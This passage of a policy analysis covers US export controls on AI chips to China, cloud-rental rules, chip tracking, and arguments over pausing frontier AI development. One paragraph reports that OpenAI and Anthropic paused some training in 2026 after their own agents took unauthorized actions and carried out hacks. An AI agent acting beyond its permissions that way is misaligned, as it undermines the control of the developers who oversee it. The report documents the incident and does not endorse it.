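- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

The old stocks of foreign high-bandwidth memory will probably run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If smugglers brought in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, Huawei's output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more, because its manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

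Even Huawei's past output depended heavily on breaches of the export controls. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. He thinks they may have gone into most or all of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. By ChinaTalk's count, those two models account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that China has produced at home. If McGuire is right, as much as 60% of the computing power inside China comes from chips that breached the controls, either as finished chips or because their dies were made illicitly. The smuggling estimates leave out these dies because they cover only finished chips and servers.

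Without the controls, China might have about 4 million H100-equivalents. This estimate assumes that China would hold a fifth of the world total, based on the low end of its share of Nvidia's revenue before 2022, which McGuire puts at 20% to 25%. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk's median) |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
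| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

Even with smuggled chips included, China therefore has about 3 million chips' worth less foreign compute than it would have if its share had held steady. If every domestic and rented chip was a response to the controls, the shortfall drops to about 1.2 million. Both numbers are probably too high, because American companies' huge spending on data centres would have reduced China's share anyway, and Nvidia's earlier revenue included graphics cards for video games. But only a very large error would reduce the effect to zero. The tripling of H200 prices also suggests a real shortage, though Beijing's import limits contributed to that.

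### The dispute over compute as a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, is an early full statement of the case for controls. It argues that governments can detect compute, deny access to it and count it, and stresses that a few companies dominate the supply. McGuire adds that the compute needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country short of chips falls further behind each year.

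Critics answer that computing power is a poor guide to what a country or a model can do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China gains an advantage by using open-weight models in its factories and collecting the data they generate. This takes far less compute than frontier training, so a chip control could fully achieve its aim without preventing this. The shortage of compute may also have led Chinese labs to use it more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) credits the shortage with encouraging many of the techniques that Chinese labs have since published.

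Supporters of the controls reply that efficient techniques also help whoever has the most chips, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint. This argument holds for the race at the frontier but is weaker for a particular dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls as methods improve. Chip controls can delay a Chinese lab's first model with such an ability, but they can't keep it out of reach permanently. The controls are therefore more useful for influencing who leads than for preventing a dangerous model from existing anywhere.

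Another objection is that controls push China to do without American chips. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that selling China good chips would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Chinese production has grown since 2022, but Hugging Face shows only that this growth coincided with the controls. Kyle Chan, in testimony to Congress, describes an aggressive drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors that would be hard to weaken by selling China chips. The offers of H20 and H200 chips came close to testing Sacks's idea, and Beijing turned most of the chips away to protect its own industry. This is strong evidence against the belief that sales would have kept China dependent.

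The critics still have a point about the years before 2022, when Chinese firms bought Nvidia chips freely and had little commercial reason to choose Huawei. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had no other supplier. Supporters can accept this and reply that, as long as the equipment controls hold, Chinese chipmakers can have plenty of orders and still lack the lithography machines to fill them. This makes Dutch and Japanese cooperation more important than any decision about a single chip. If that cooperation failed, chip controls would lose much of their effect within a few years.

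People also disagree about whether to trade the controls away. In 2025 China responded to American restrictions by cutting off rare earths and magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had to resume sales to get those shipments moving again, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Washington gave up part of a control to recover supplies it had before the dispute, though a defender of the deal can say that the United States needed the magnets and had something to offer for them. The deal also showed that the controls were negotiable, which gave Beijing a reason to retaliate again and Chinese companies a reason to wait for better terms. A control can still be useful in bargaining if its holder would be content to give it up, but officials who believe that compute decides the AI race would not be content to do so.

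### What each side expected

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. McGuire says the controls that followed were meant to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. The policy has largely worked in compute, where the gap is enormous, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It has had much less effect on the American lead in models, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than a year. Officials who expected a lead in chips to produce an equal lead in AI overestimated this lever. The H200 decision also brought back the approach Sullivan had rejected, because it allows China to buy a chip from the previous generation.

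Nvidia made a different error, if its public statements reflected what it believed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, he once pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. By the end of 2024, three newspapers had reported widespread smuggling, and in March 2026 prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges.

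On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said he had first suspected diversion "around 2025" (International Business Times UK, *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything and blamed a supply chain in which chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

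Nvidia could see more than Huang's denials of smuggling implied, although it couldn't track every chip it sold. Its staff inspected large installations, including a $120 million order arranged by a broker whom Epoch AI counts among the smugglers. The company also had good reason not to look harder, because proof of smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter rules on a profitable product. Huang's denials were also hard to reconcile with his claim that export controls had not slowed China, since smuggling helps explain why the controls hadn't slowed it more.

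Chinese leaders seem to have been too optimistic about how soon they could do without foreign chips. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the People's Daily that there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions, because Huawei could link many weaker chips to match the best foreign systems, TechCentral reported. Huawei has shown that this works for a single system, with a design that links 384 chips where Nvidia's equivalent links 72. But this approach needs more chips, which Huawei is short of. McGuire estimates that by 2027 Huawei will have built fewer than 5,000 of those systems, even on generous assumptions, while Nvidia will have built almost 300,000 comparable ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. When Beijing agreed in July 2026 to allow imports of some Nvidia H200 chips, analysts quoted in *Game-changer?*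 (Feng, 2026) said the purpose was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

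## Restricting rented computing power and tracking chips

A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip can rent remote access to one in Malaysia. US export rules barely restricted such access until November 2026, by which time it had become one of China's main sources of computing power.

### Why the export rules missed renting

Export controls cover goods, software and technology that somebody ships or transmits. BIS advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives none of these things, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023, it required a licence for chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule left unclear whether a chip that a Malaysian company owned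 and rented to a Chinese company was "for" the Chinese company. The industry assumed it wasn't, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have narrowed the gap. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, set allocations for particular countries, and controlled the weights of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The replacement took 18 months. BIS guidance issued on 13 May treated training a model for a Chinese company as a red flag, meaning that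 a supplier should look into possible military-intelligence or weapons use, but it still allowed ordinary commercial training.

During that time Chinese companies rented computing power openly and on a large scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and how Tencent gained access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese provider in a $1.2 billion deal. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

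The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that China got 24% of its AI computing power through remote access and about 22% through smuggling, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, on the Russian site ServerNews, reports the institute's estimate that China had about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which it rented about 1 million. Without new restrictions, the institute expects China to have 8.8 million by the end of 2027 and to rent 2.8 million of them.

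ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's total compute but a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. These figures are rough. In April ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third, and the later figure comes from a new estimation model.

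### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced the replacement rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

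The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If an operator in Johor takes on a Chinese customer and passes the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", even though the chips don't move. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it imported the chips.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across the chips that restricted companies can use. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is

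12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

By National Law Review's calculations, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips also exceed the limit, as do five of its 72-chip GB200 racks. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to about 45 times the limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million units a year without a licence. The new limit is fixed, so it will allow fewer chips with each generation as chips improve.

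An obvious way round any threshold is to split the capacity across sites. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 600 H100s in each of four buildings, each building provides about 9.5 million units, which is under the limit, but the customer has 38 million in total. BIS therefore counts "linked data centres" as one, meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. Sites that run separately may escape the rule, but they are much less useful for a large training run.

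A customer could also rent from many unconnected providers. Collecting 50,000 H100s in lots of 757 would take 67 providers, and the customer would then have to train one model across all their sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are far larger, but splitting the training this way will become more practical if these methods keep improving.

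Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the rule requires an operator to add together what separate restricted customers rent. If it doesn't, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same data centre without a licence.

Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. A server maker must obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks also cover customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

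The rule does not exempt existing contracts. An operator that already provides a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, and having applied is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold. Officials will decide applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for them to weigh.

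The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, as a shopping site or video app does. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but it will be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance run recommender systems and also build frontier models, and the same chips can do both. Unless somebody checks how the chips are used, the exemption depends on customers telling the truth about it.

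A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports shipments every month. The data-centre rule has no such exemption, so an American cloud company in Malaysia also needs a licence to serve Alibaba above the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except in deals between approved companies.

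The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Virginia that it is no longer allowed to rent in Johor. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States, but that preference may weaken once those countries are closed to them.

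It is also unclear how much of this BIS has the authority to do. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. Tan argued in May that BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip exports, and had chosen not to. If that is right, the government had more control over new shipments than it used. Its authority looks weaker over chips that left the United States years ago, because it depends on treating a new customer as a transfer.

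BIS now says that some past rentals of computing power were illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as having required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power, and says companies that broke the rule should report themselves. This will surprise operators who relied on its earlier advice about cloud services.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

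All these rules depend on knowing where chips are. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, was a known and important Nvidia customer, but the US government took about two years to act against it.

Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is evidence of diversion, but it does not prove smuggling, since chips can be in storage, in transit or at a site nobody counted. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Finding such a gap requires both import records and a count on site, which different people usually hold.

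The US inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

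The US blacklisted Megaspeed only after a scandal. On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China rejects. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and returned on 23 November after President Trump lobbied the board. The same day, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had financed Megaspeed through one of its Malaysian units, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and plans to challenge it.

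The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it probably blocked few purchases. McGuire, the former official, also complained that BIS had left out a footnote that extends such listings to foreign-made goods, even though a Taiwanese factory makes nearly all Nvidia's chips. BIS rejects this, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* agrees that other rules already cover those chips wherever they are made. Malaysia's response may matter more, because it affects chips Megaspeed already has. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Malaysia's government said it would tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

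On-site counts can also fail. In December 2025, a US export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's servers. According to an indictment described in Mint, staff showed the officer dummy servers carrying stickers they had peeled off the real ones, which had gone to China.

### Which tracking tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how close 20 tools for monitoring and controlling chips are to being used. Some of the tools that matter most for renting and smuggling are below.

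| Tool | What it does | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show how many chips a customer uses and for how long | In use | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Workload classification | Tells AI training from other work | Works if the customer cooperates | No systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
| Site inspection | Confirms that chips are present | In use | Needs many inspectors and can't be continuous |
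| Customer checks | Establish who is renting and who owns them | Near-term | Customers can spread their work over several providers |
| Location verification by software | Shows roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Doesn't show who is using the chip |
| Metering on the chip | Counts the operations it performs | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Off-switches | Stop a chip unless someone renews its permission | Needs research | New designs take years to replace old chips |
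| Shared control of training runs | Lets a run start only if several parties sign | Speculative | No prototype |

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an exchange between a chip in Shenzhen and a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work estimating that a few dozen servers could cover the world for under $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. In November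 Nvidia began to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

Tracking chips' locations would help against smuggling, but it would not reveal that a Chinese lab is renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where its owner says it is. Customer checks are the main defence against unlawful renting, but a shell company can defeat them. Billing records could help providers find suspicious customers, such as a company that claims to run a small shopping site but uses 700 H100s around the clock for two months.

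On-chip meters and off-switches would be harder to evade. One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which stops working unless it regularly receives a new signed permission. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. But chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and it would take another four years to become common enough to matter. Even if work started promptly, the hardware would not be widespread until about 2032. The same delay would affect attempts to verify an international pause in training.

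For now, enforcement depends on paperwork and visits. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, one of them in Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, with new officers in Malaysia and Thailand, and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds the positions.

### The argument over cloud controls

Supporters of the new rule argue that if a chip is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese company, letting the company use it over the internet makes little sense, because training a model doesn't require owning the hardware. They add that remote access weakened Washington's bargaining position on chip sales, since Beijing could refuse the H200 while Chinese labs trained on better chips abroad.

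Opponents reply that the United States can use this lever only once. A rented chip stays under someone else's control, so Washington could have let China grow dependent on rentals and cut them off in a crisis. This argument is stronger for rentals than for sales, because a buyer keeps the chip after a cutoff. But waiting lets Chinese labs train more models on rented chips, and they would keep those models too. The Institute for Progress expected the rented share to reach almost a third by the end of 2027. Holding the cutoff in reserve also does little good if officials can't tell when to use it.

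Tan also raises the loss of intelligence. American agencies can legally demand information about foreign customers from American cloud providers, so they may be able to see what Chinese developers are doing. This argument has some force for American companies' data centres, but less for the Malaysian and Singaporean operators that served much of the Chinese demand. Chinese companies may have chosen some of those operators to avoid such demands.

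Retaliation is a more serious worry. China makes 93% of the world's magnets and could cut off supplies again, as it did in 2025.

### What Malaysia and Singapore want

Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, and built much of the capacity for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, often on contracts of five to seven years. Those Chinese companies treated the supply as secure even though a foreign government could cut it off. Some data-centre operators were more careful and wrote contracts that let them stop service if US rules changed.

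The hosts now need new customers to replace the Chinese ones. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with ByteDance as a major customer, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Journal that only American firms could match the lost Chinese demand. American firms may welcome the space because they face local opposition and other obstacles to building at home. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has also talked of restricting American companies' data centres abroad, which could leave the region short of both Chinese and American customers.

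Malaysia has some leverage because US officers depend on local cooperation, and only the Malaysian government can order a local data centre to drop a client. So far it has used that power to help Washington. Besides acting against the seven listed companies, it will make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that BIS has threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations where countries tolerate evasion, which gives Malaysia good reason to cooperate. Singapore has more at stake as a corporate base, since Megaspeed, its parent company and Apex are all there.

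Both countries could turn to Chinese chips if American conditions became too burdensome. This threat is weak while Chinese suppliers have few chips to export, but it would become stronger if Huawei produced more.

### What the rule might change, and how to tell

ChinaTalk forecasts that the rule will add about six months to the American lead, provided the Commerce Department enforces it. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough check. If China lost all of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents it would have rented by the end of 2027 and replaced none, it would have 6 million instead of 8.8 million. With steady growth, it would otherwise have passed 6 million in about May 2027, so the loss would set its supply back by seven or eight months.

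China will replace some of that compute, so the delay in its total supply should be shorter. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and may move up to half of it to Chinese suppliers. But those suppliers can't make enough chips, so Chinese cloud companies' total spending on AI will probably grow more slowly. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* lists other sources of compute, including stockpiles, the H200s in Hong Kong, and middlemen who might rent in Japan or Kazakhstan. The data-centre rule applies in those countries too, so renting there at scale would mean hiding the customer. Smaller labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) have fewer reserves than Tencent or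 Alibaba and will probably suffer most.

Several signs should be visible by late February 2027:

- **Licences.** The forecast assumes that BIS will refuse most large rentals. If it grants Alibaba or ByteDance licences for tens of thousands of chips, the rule will buy little time.
- **Tenants.** American customers moving into Malaysian data centres would show that Chinese ones had left. Operators who served only Chinese clients may instead smuggle their chips into China, as some in the industry told the Journal. Malaysia's new disclosures could expose this, because a data centre that has sent its chips away uses less electricity.
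- **Penalties.** Damac, a Dubai operator that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Others may wait to see whether anyone gets punished. If February passes with many unlicensed rentals and no penalties, they will have their answer.
- **Delayed models.** Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now miss the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year if it loses all its overseas compute, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's term for AI).

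The last of these is the weakest evidence. American labs have also been blocking Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs, which could delay the same releases. And because existing rentals can continue until 17 February, Chinese labs have a strong incentive to use them as much as possible before then. Several strong Chinese models could therefore appear in early 2027 even if the rule works, and its effect on large pre-training runs may not show until later in the year.

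## Slowing or pausing development

Governments use chip controls to slow AI development in other countries. A lab can also slow its own work, and a government can make the labs in its country slow theirs. The usual objection is that someone else will then build the same thing.

### "Someone else will build it"

The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals are close behind.
2. They won't slow down just because the leader does.
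3. It matters who gets there first.
4. The leader could do nothing useful with the extra time.

The claims about rivals imply a limit on how long a delay can last. The claim about extra time implies that the delay would be worthless, and the claim about being first implies that restraint would also be harmful.

How close the rivals are depends on which ones are meant. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. That figure is based on public release dates, but American labs often keep their best models in-house for months, so the article suggests adding about two months to the gap.

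Chinese labs are this close partly because they follow American ones. They buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, copy methods that American labs have already proved, and train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends that should give them a 13-month lead, but distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream and loses some of the shelter if the leader brakes. The 6.5-month estimate rests on thin evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, but it suggests that Chinese labs would also slow down if the American labs they follow did. American rivals depend less on any one leader, so the premise that rivals would carry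 on at the same speed is much stronger if a single American lab stops.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much a national slowdown would reduce the American lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute corresponds to a little over three months of lead. If American labs gave up half their compute, their 13-month lead would shrink to just under 10 months. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If the labs kept building at full speed and only delayed releases, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and the gap might not shrink at all.

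The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are little evidence of whether one American lab would slow down because a rival had, since each lab was reacting to its own agents' misbehaviour. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both labs paused some training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and receives a score.

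*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a formal model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four parameters: the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse for it than it had thought, but not when its chip supply is cut. Evidence about the danger could therefore lead a rival that refuses to slow down to change its mind.

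President Trump's case for being first is that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him. Amodei also thinks that authoritarian states must not get there first. One objection is that winning is worthless if the winner can't control the system. Those who want to keep racing answer that a careless rival could cause the same disaster, so the most careful lab should lead. That is close to Anthropic's founding idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a leading lab's good practices spread to its competitors, but he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also draws others into the race to superintelligence, which isn't worthwhile if even the best lab's precautions fall far short.

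Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could learn little from them about preventing either. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists an older argument that labs should get as near to dangerous AI as they can, then stop and do the safety work. Anyone who accepts that argument already favours a pause, and disagrees with those who want one now only about when it should start.

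Extra time now looks useful, but a short delay may not be enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

### What Anthropic announced

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training, which will start in January instead of November. He repeated that he considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI reported that he will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

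Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research (work that makes future models more capable). Staff may use the model immediately for alignment, security and safety work.

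Anthropic plans to use the delay for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to these projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Better security is worth having even if no rival slows down, because the company would lose its lead in a day if someone stole the model weights.

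Outsiders can't check much of this. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date, and nobody outside will see training begin. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay five weeks earlier, on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show whether investors thought the delay would cost the company little.

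An earlier act of restraint may have set its developer back further. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a large part of a several-month lead.

### How six weeks shrinks to two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay's effect. The median estimate was that the delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

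The number is so small because researchers still invent methods, test them in smaller experiments and improve existing models through post-training while the large training run is delayed. When the run starts in January, it can use six more weeks of discoveries, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. The lab mainly loses the help its researchers would have had from getting a new model six weeks earlier.

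A much simpler calculation than the project's, with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose that research with the new model runs 1 + *g* times as fast as with the old one. A delay of *D* days then loses *gD* days of research at the old speed, and the lab makes this up in *gD* / (1 + *g*) days once it has the new model. For a delay of 42 days:

| During the six weeks | Time lost |
|---|---|
| Research continues; the new model would have made it 6% faster | 2.4 days |
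| Research continues; the new model would have made it 25% faster | 8.4 days |
| Research continues; the new model would have doubled its speed | 21 days |
| All research stops | 42 days |

The delay would therefore matter more if the next model were a far better researcher than the current one, if Anthropic also stopped its other research, or if progress depended on a new round of pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suspect that progress doesn't depend on new pre-training, and that post-training alone could turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers.

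OpenAI's own record partly supports them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's pre-training in November. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from something other than pre-training. But pre-training has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so delaying it would probably set the company back more today than in 2024.

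The 14-day wait has more effect in the model than the six-week delay because it applies to every new AI model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

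Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays exceed a single wait because they build up over successive AI models, but they stay modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that neither delay comes near the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

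All these estimates come from one model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. If AI speeds up research less than it does in the model, a lab loses less by waiting.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

A lab that slows alone leaves its rivals free to continue, so people inside the labs have looked for a way to slow together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed an open letter about automated AI development. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the signatories asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare now so that it has the option of a slowdown, using policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

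Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow the internal research that drives the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

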